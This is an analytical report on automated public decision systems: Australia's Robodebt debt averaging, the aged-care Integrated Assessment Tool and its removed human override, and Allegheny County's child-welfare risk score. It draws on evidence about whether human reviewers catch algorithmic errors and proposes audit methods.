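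The Acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* in April 2017. He criticised the system's planning and testing, but Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quotes him as saying it was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That was true if somebody entered the right income for each fortnight. Both departments later cited the report, along with Pratt's assurance, to defend the scheme. Around the same time, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme, which Campbell decided not to receive, according to the Royal Commission.

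The draft of a 2019 follow-up report contained a section on legality that could have corrected the mistake. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" and pressed him to leave the section out, and he agreed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced the published version, which reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations of 2017, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness.

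### Tribunal rulings that the department accepted and ignored

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. Before ruling, he had asked the department to address specific legal questions. Its written reply left out two of them and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

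The department decided it had no grounds to appeal against Carney's ruling, but kept averaging other people's income. It did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, though Kyrou says it should have. It argued that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. The 114 favourable decisions show this was true, but disagreement between members was a good reason to seek a ruling from a higher body. In May 2018 somebody in the department recommended against challenging another decision because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

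Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That seems fair, but the department already had summaries of the cases about the online system, and Bundy sent them to its chief counsel, Ms Musolino, in April and May 2017. The secretary had a legal duty to have regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the Royal Commission found that nobody had passed on the adverse ones.

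One ruling, by Carney, did reach Leon in early 2018. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" and Musolino said no. The Royal Commission thought it reasonable for Leon, as a new secretary, to rely on this answer, but found that Musolino had good reason to know that the department's legal position was weak.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice on averaging. Campbell by then headed the department, and the Royal Commission considered the advice highly problematic for her. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the draft finalised. Its legal unit left the matter to the officials who had requested the advice, and they did nothing with it.

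### The lawsuits that ended averaging

In February 2019 a recipient, Ms Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Five days later, Human Services recalculated it. In March government lawyers wrote in draft advice that she had good prospects, and recommended a senior legal opinion on the whole scheme. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

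Human Services took five months to prepare its questions for the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. His opinion that averaging was unlawful arrived on 24 September, but the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not receive it until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. No court had yet ruled on the practice, but the lawsuits had forced the government to obtain a legal opinion that it could not easily ignore.

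### The money, and who was responsible

SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reports a total of A$1.76 billion in about 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, or roughly A$3,300 per person. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

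It did not find that everyone involved had acted dishonestly. The two officials who developed the idea believed that the department had always used averaging, and there was no evidence that they knew it was unlawful at that stage. Marise Payne, then minister for Human Services, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. The findings against others were harsher, and several of those people disputed them:

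| | Royal Commission's finding | The person's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | Her failure to correct it was an "oversight" |
| Morrison | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question | Officials had told him that averaging was an established practice |
| Robert | Defended the debts' accuracy with statistics he knew could not be right | Ministers had a duty to defend government programmes |

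The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasoning that a second inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The Anti-Corruption Commission began an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services officials in 2015, as had Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

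Morrison was among those cleared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argues that the investigation rejected the finding that he misled Cabinet and showed that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the investigators attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, which is an important point in his favour. But the investigators were examining whether anyone's conduct in specific events was corrupt, so they did not settle whether a careful minister should have asked more questions.

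### What the Royal Commission recommended

Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations directly concern automated decisions. The first is a consistent legal framework that would give people a clear way to seek review, require departments to explain their automation in plain language, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. The government has yet to say when it will publish a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The second is a body to monitor and audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability of automated decisions.

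The second list omits legality. An auditor who followed it might have repeated the Ombudsman's 2017 approach of examining the system's usability and fairness while relying on the department's account of the law. Publishing the business rules would have been more useful, because any welfare lawyer could then have compared the averaging formula with the legislation.

Other recommendations more directly address the points where the warnings stopped. Budget proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they decided not to. They should also have a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and the tribunal should publish those decisions.

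### Tribunal decisions as a warning signal

An agency could keep a tally for each rule it applies, recording how many tribunal decisions rejected the rule, how many accepted it, and what the agency did after each loss. The reasonable responses to a loss are to appeal, change the rule, or explain in writing why the ruling depends on the facts of one case. A loss with none of these responses is unanswered. Staff would need to tag each decision with the rule at issue, which takes much less time than analysing all 13,000 decisions in depth.

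The tribunal's first tier rejected the averaging rule in 431 of about 545 decisions, or 79%. The department appealed none of these losses to the second tier, and changed the rule 986 days after Carney's ruling of March 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's later observation that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing.

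As in the invented benefits system, a high success rate on appeal can coexist with a very low correction rate. The 431 decisions amount to roughly one for every 1,800 debts, and the department could comply with all of them without changing any other debt.

With Robodebt, a single well-reasoned ruling applied to every debt that rested on the same calculation. One ruling that a method is unlawful should therefore be enough to require the agency to respond. The percentage of cases it loses matters mainly for disputes about facts.

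Kyrou is confident that the tribunal would have acted by March 2017 under reforms that include compulsory publication of significant decisions and a duty on its president to report systemic problems. Carney is more cautious in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, where he calls the reforms promising but untested against systemic harm and says they do little about its structural causes.

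The tally would omit people who never appeal, so a rule with few losses is not necessarily sound. It would also miss debts that the agency cancels before the tribunal rules, so somebody should count withdrawn debts as well. Even a prompt ruling arrives after the agency has sent out demands, whereas the comparison with manual calculations was available in 2014, before Human Services had sent any.

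## The aged-care assessment tool: consistent decisions that assessors could not change

Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to decide how much government-funded help an older person gets at home, and how soon. The tool became compulsory on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect and the Support at Home programme began. An assessor who thinks the IAT has underestimated somebody's needs cannot lawfully replace its result, whereas a Robodebt officer who checked a recipient's payslips could lawfully have dropped a false debt.

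### From an interview to a funding level

The department pays outside organisations to assess people. In *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, values their five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion. An assessor interviews the older person about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances, and enters the answers in the IAT. Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, which are standard tests of things like memory and movement.

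The software converts the answers into scores, then applies fixed rules to place the person in one of eight funding levels, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that a one-level mistake changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

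These rules rest on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need. It would have been better to assess a large number of people, record the care each one received and check how much care led to good results, but the Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. The article also argues that errors in the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. Some errors might cancel out, and the only way to find out is to compare the tool's results with people's real needs.

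A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits, and the wait can matter as much as the funding level. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help they had been promised, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. One family, whose complaint appears in Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, said their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease.

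Finally, an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the services under section 65 of the Act and sets the funding level under section 78. Officials summarised the law in an internal email of October 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The delegate must set the level by the methods the rules prescribe, which for Support at Home means using the algorithm, so a person makes every decision in the legal sense but cannot choose the level.

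| Part of the decision | Where it comes from | Can an assessor or delegate replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the IAT | The assessor's interview | Yes |
| Funding level for ongoing home support | Classification algorithm | No |
| Priority category | Priority algorithm | No |
| Move to short-term care or a nursing home | The assessor's recommendation | Yes, in listed circumstances |
| Support plan | The assessor and the older person | Yes, within limits set by the result |

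### How assessors lost the override

Early guidance from the department promised assessors an override function, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override*. The government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the change took effect. That date emerged at a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*

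The department drafted an announcement for 31 October 2025, the day before the new limits applied, telling assessors that they "should not use the override function" to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The function still existed for short-term care and nursing homes, so an inspector who checked only whether the software had an override would have found one. If neither the assessor nor the delegate may choose another level, the algorithm's result is the decision, although the department called it a "recommendation" in its talking points from the same time.

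In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Sam Rae, the aged care minister, replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Assessors do provide input through the interview, but Ryan was asking about what happens afterwards. When Senator David Pocock later asked officials at a hearing what the assessors were for, the answer was that they were there to run the tool. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

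### The argument from consistency

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the department's argument that aged-care funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. The argument is serious because a generous assessor and a strict one can give two neighbours with the same needs different funding. Assessors also meet the person asking for help but not the people further back in the queue, so their overrides would probably raise funding more often than lower it. Raising 10,000 people by one level each would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year, and with a fixed budget, other people would have to wait longer.

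However, the algorithm guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same level, and assessors supply the answers. One assessor might record that a man needs some help with washing, and another that he cannot wash himself at all. Under the rules, his funding would then depend on which assessor visited him. To find out how consistent the whole process is, the department would have to send two assessors separately to the same people and count how often both visits led to the same level. Running one set of answers through the software twice would not test whether assessors agree.

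People can also give identical answers but have different needs, just as people with identical tax records had different debts under Robodebt. This seems to have happened with people whose health was deteriorating quickly. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for motor neurone disease, after the IAT's results had repeatedly failed to reflect the urgency of such cases. Assessors could have corrected these cases one at a time if they had been able to override the tool, but instead patients had to wait for the government to make an exception for their disease.

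A limited budget is a reason to control the total cost of overrides, but the department could do this without banning them. It could require written reasons and look into assessors who override far more often than their colleagues. It is also unclear how tight the budget was. The MP Rebekha Sharkie said in Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which Rae blamed on providers' limited capacity. The consistency of the tool's decisions doesn't show whether assessors would use an override well.

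### What the trials tested

The department also defends the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, responded that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The department's own papers largely support him. The 2023 trial ran for three months and produced 22,002 assessments, mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were good enough for this, but did not review the modelling. It said that whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker" was outside the scope of its review. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before using it to determine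 anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

Taylor Fry noticed that very few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. This gap is worrying because critics fear the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs.

The 200,000 assessments cannot have justified removing the override, because the government had decided to remove it before they took place. They were also not a trial of the final version. The department required assessors to restart any assessment in progress on 1 November 2025, even if the interview was over and only the delegate's decision remained. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) explains that this was to ensure assessors used the right IAT. The new Act may be part of the reason for the restarts,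 but if the old results could not be used for individuals, it is hard to treat them as evidence that the new tool works.

Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials told the Senate they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. Liao reports that the Senate also heard evidence that nobody had trialled it before the rollout. The 2023 trial could show whether the questions were workable, but not whether the final rules convert the answers into the right level of funding.

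### The Ombudsman's findings

Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. His central finding was that current law does not let assessors replace the system's decisions on funding or priority, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate.

Anderson also wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He alleged a misunderstanding of the rules, whereas in Robodebt officials had legal advice that averaging might be unlawful and kept it from the people who needed it.

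The public had no adequate explanation of how an assessor's entries led to a result, and Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box". He found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions, and that it had used complaints too little to detect faults.

The ombudsman's findings on contractors damage the consistency argument most directly. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not enforced the quality-control terms in its contracts or checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. If the department doesn't know who is collecting the answers or how well they do it, it has little basis for claiming that people with the same needs get the same level.

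Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so Orange City Life's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate seems to go further than his investigation could. His findings on control do not depend on how accurate the algorithm is. If independent clinicians later found that 98% of funding levels were right, 2,000 of every 100,000 people would still have the wrong level, and an assessor who noticed could not replace it. If only 70% were right, the lack of an override would harm many more people, but assessors would still have no authority to change the level.

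### How to test for legal authority

Before observing any assessors, an auditor can check who has the authority to change a result. For each result that affects a person, she asks the agency which legal provision allows someone to substitute a different result, who may do so, and on what grounds. She then checks whether the staff manual and the software match the agency's answer. Finally, she gives staff a fictional case in which the result is plainly wrong and asks them to issue the right one. She records who managed it, how long it took, and whether they had to alter the person's answers.

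With the IAT, she could have stopped after the first question. The law bars assessors from overriding the result for ongoing home support, so the override rate is zero. If overrides are the only way to correct a result, the catch rate at the assessment stage is also zero, however skilled the assessors are. Poland's employment service would have passed the legal part of the test because its advisers had formal authority to override results, but it would have failed the practical part because some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

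The auditor should ask lawyers who do not work for the programme to check the agency's legal answer. If Anderson is right about the department's understanding of its own framework, its staff could have given a confident but wrong answer.

She needs to know about altered answers because assessors still control what goes into the tool. An assessor who is convinced that a level is too low might change the answers to describe the person as frailer than they are. The person may then get suitable funding, but the record is false and the department learns nothing about the fault in its rules. If the system logs edits, the department could count how often assessors change answers after seeing a result. A high count would help the department decide where to investigate, but it would not prove cheating, since some edits correct honest mistakes.

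### Why 59% is a warning sign and not an error rate

An older person who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review. Liao reported in July 2026 that the department had received 989 requests since the IAT became compulsory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June it had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
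| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on their merits and changed the decision in 132 of them, or 59%. The published categories leave out another 65 requests. If reviewers decided all of those on their merits too, the share of decisions changed could be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

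The review figures are consistent with almost any error rate for the algorithm. The 59% figure covers only people who asked for a review, most of whom had a reason to think something went wrong. If the department assessed, for example, 100,000 people in the same period, the 132 changed decisions would be 0.13% of the total. That isn't an error rate either, because many people with the wrong level will never have asked for a review, either because they didn't know how the tool had reached it or because the process was too stressful.

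A changed decision also doesn't show what went wrong. The reviewer may have seen newer medical evidence or corrected something the assessor recorded badly. If reviewers must apply the same rules as delegates, they cannot change a level when the answers are accurate but the rules are at fault. Cases of faulty rules, the defect critics complain about most, would then be among the 92 affirmed decisions or the people who were told there was nothing to review, rather than among the 132 changed decisions.

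Still, when reviewers change more decisions than they affirm, the department should find out why. It could start by sorting the 132 cases by cause. It should also find out why people withdrew, since a person may withdraw after getting a satisfactory new assessment or after giving up. The rise in requests is weaker evidence, because press coverage may have encouraged people to complain.

Estimating the error rate would require independent clinicians to assess a random sample of people without knowing what level the algorithm had given them. With 400 people, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Two clinicians should assess each person, because they would sometimes disagree. Anderson's report supports an independent clinical evaluation but does not prescribe this design.

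### Can outsiders reproduce a result?

On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to work out a person's result. EconoTimes mentions no similar release for the priority algorithm.

To reproduce a funding level, an outsider needs to know every question that counts, the points each answer earns, the order of the rules and the cut-offs between levels. She also needs the version of the algorithm in force when the level was set, because the department has changed it before.

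Missing answers are a particular problem with the IAT because assessors use many of its instruments only when a person meets certain criteria. In the 2023 trial, fewer than 3% of people completed the depression scale. If the published rules gave points for a depression score but did not cover people without one, an outsider could calculate the level for very few people.

The department could settle the question with 300 past assessments, used with people's consent and with their names removed. It would give two outside analysts the recorded answers but not the levels, and each would work out the levels independently using the published documents. If both matched the department on all 300, the true mismatch rate would probably be below 1%. If they disagreed with each other, the rules would be ambiguous. If they agreed with each other but not with the department, the published rules would differ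 from those in the software, or an input would be missing.

Older people could benefit from the same information. If the department sent a woman her recorded answers and the rules, an advocate could work out which answers had determined her level. They might find that the assessor had recorded her as able to climb stairs when she can't, an error much easier to contest than an unexplained number. However, reproducing the level would not show that it suited her needs. Robodebt's averages were easy to reproduce, but averaging was still the wrong way to establish a debt.

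### Proposals to restore the override

Anderson recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

A bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, was already before the Senate in July. It would allow qualified assessors to vary the algorithm's output when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to reassessment. That right is important because an override for future assessments would not help people who already have the wrong level.

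In late November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let humans intervene at the point of assessment. Senators from across the political spectrum supported the change, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. Some argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate need. They may be right, but the reviews cannot establish this, and the case for an override does not depend on it.

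The government has so far preferred to let assessors refer results they consider wrong to the department, through an escalation process it announced in July. Liao reports that the algorithm still determined the final funding under this process. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the process "a sensible approach" and asked for more detail on appeals. Anderson doubted that it was enough. The government now expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

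A referral route would keep decisions more uniform than thousands of individual overrides would, and a small team could record its reasons carefully. But it would be slower, and the person deciding would usually not have met the applicant. For somebody with a fast-moving disease, a delay of a few weeks may matter more than the difference between two funding levels. The route's value will depend largely on whether the official who receives a case can choose a different level. If the official can only correct the answers and run the algorithm again, assessors will still have no way to correct a bad rule, although they will have a new way to report bad data.

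## Do human reviewers catch errors? The Allegheny child-welfare score and later experiments

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, makes more than 80 decisions a day about reports that a child may be at risk. For most of these reports, hotline staff called screeners decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), software that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners and their supervisors can disregard the score, whereas Australia's aged-care assessors must accept their tool's result. In the AFST's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores, which let researchers check whether staff who had the authority to correct an error did so.

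### How the tool scored a report

The developers built the AFST using nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The first version had two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home, and the other the chance that somebody would report the child again. Both used county records about the people named in the report, including their past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. The tool turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report.

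If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screener also saw a "mandatory screen-in" label. The county could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved. The tool did not affect whether the county investigated reports of physical or sexual abuse, because state law requires it to investigate all of them.

### The glitch as a natural experiment

The fault was in the tool's live database queries, which returned zeros for some inputs, so a parent with a long record could look like one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Setting up such an experiment on purpose would have been unethical, because it would have given staff false information about children who might be in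 danger.

The researchers first checked whether screeners paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for, but which reports it investigated changed. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They then looked at what happened when the score was wrong:

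| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports displayed with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports displayed with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners did best when the fault had understated a risk. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly investigated fewer of these reports only in the highest band.

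The investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners' judgement was sound. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those with an understated score led to a case for services, compared with 15% of the others. These decisions are useful evidence because investigators never see the score.

### What the glitch study can and cannot show

Staff declined to investigate 43% of the reports that had the mandatory label by mistake. A family whose correct score was 16 may well have needed a visit, so this figure doesn't measure how often staff caught errors. We also don't know how many of these families staff would have investigated without any score, because the researchers could not reproduce the glitch for reports made before the tool existed. If, for example, staff would have investigated 45% of them anyway, the false label led to extra investigations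 in 12% of the cases.

In this study, "wrong" means that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, or a good prediction that has little to do with whether the current call justifies an investigation. The study therefore shows that staff could often compensate for faulty inputs, but not that they would notice a model that gave too much weight to, say, past use of public services.

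De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well partly because they heard the caller's account and could look up the county's records themselves, so they had the correct information even when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and staff hired later may not do as well. The tool displayed only a score, without its inputs or an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded screeners that they did not need to check the records.

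If the displayed score made no difference for the riskiest reports, it is hard to explain why the county investigated many more of them after it adopted the tool. Perhaps having to run the tool made staff examine the records more closely. The study could not test this because it could not vary one part of the process at a time.

### How the tool has changed

The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It also introduced defaults, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes in a review of research on the tool. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a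 "low-risk" label, and the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do so.

In 2016–17 the screeners were particularly good at catching understated scores. Today an understated score could trigger the low-risk default, and a supervisor would have to override it. The glitch study can't show how often staff would still catch the error, so the county would have to test the new arrangement separately.

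The same review cites interviews with screeners who didn't know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Even so, another study in the review found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory labels, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply about a third. Neither figure measures how often the overrides were right.

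### Did the tool improve decisions?

Evaluations of the AFST generally compare decisions before and after its introduction, so they measure the combined effect of the software, its users and the policies around it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found no evidence that the first version had made screeners more consistent, which was one of its purposes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) summarises a second study, by Stanford researchers, which found that the county investigated fewer low-risk reports and substantially more high-risk ones after the tool was introduced.

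The share of investigated children who had a case opened fell by 20%. It also fell by 18.4% among abuse reports, a comparison group the tool did not affect, so other changes in the county's practice were probably responsible.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports. They also find fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups. They define these errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is itself a decision by officials and a court. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department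 of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the county's statements about accuracy and racial disparity misleading. He and colleagues had compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the screeners had reduced the disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work alone.

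These findings are compatible, because staff using the tool may treat families more equally than staff did without it and than the tool would alone. The first comparison is relevant to whether the county should have bought the tool, and the second to whether it should keep the reviewers.

Burke (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the US Justice Department had been scrutinising the Allegheny tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The county still says on its website that the tool is in use.

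### When staff mostly ignore the score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available information that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, such as investigating a family because of a false alarm, and errors of omission, such as missing a danger because no alarm appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis and machine monitoring, where there is a right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions about people, which are bound to be wrong sometimes.

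Recent child-welfare studies have found that staff mostly make the decisions they would have made without a risk score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object in principle to using algorithms.

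Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where teams could see the score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The researchers, one of whom led the AFST's development, could therefore compare similar decisions made with and without a score. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time.

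The caseworkers' explanation has some merit. The score in Haim and Vaithianathan's county left out the current allegation, which the law requires staff to assess. A caller who has just seen a bruise has information that is not in any database. But a caseworker who is wrong can give the same explanation, so the transcripts can't show which disagreements improved decisions.

### When reviewers fail or make things worse

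In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are generally unable to do what oversight policies require of them, and that these policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. He proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to democratic review. The glitch study is roughly the kind of evidence he wanted, but the county obtained it by accident and only after the tool was in use.

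In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some were given a system that discriminated, and others one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices when the system was fair.

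The tasks in these two studies were very different. An Allegheny screener could find out that a score was too low by reading one family's records. A loan officer who sees a reasonable-looking refusal of one woman's application usually can't tell that the system refuses similar women more often than similar men, because that pattern is visible only across many applications. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody monitors aggregate results and can have the system redesigned. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

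Overrides can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges received risk scores, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. They also cite research in which people given a machine's predictions improved but still did worse than the machine alone, and an experiment in which people overrode highly reliable predictions. An organisation that praises staff for every override could easily make its decisions less accurate and less fair.

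### Separating a good system from an inattentive reviewer

Suppose two offices each process 10,000 outputs and override 100, all correctly, so both report an override rate of 1%. If the software made 110 errors in the first office and 1,000 in the second, reviewers caught 91% of the errors in the first and 10% in the second.

Planting wrong outputs in the normal queue, as the EDPS checklist suggests, distinguishes the two directly. If the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones, the first office should catch about 55 of 60 and the second about 6. The organisation must intercept any planted errors that reviewers miss before they affect anyone. A child-welfare agency would have to use closed or invented cases, because it can't send an investigator to a real family as a test.

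Another option is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the output. When the organisation knows the right answer, it can then see what the output did to each decision:

| First judgement | Software's output | Final decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer caught the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The output misled the reviewer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The error went unnoticed |
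| Wrong | Right | Right | The output helped the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The override did harm |

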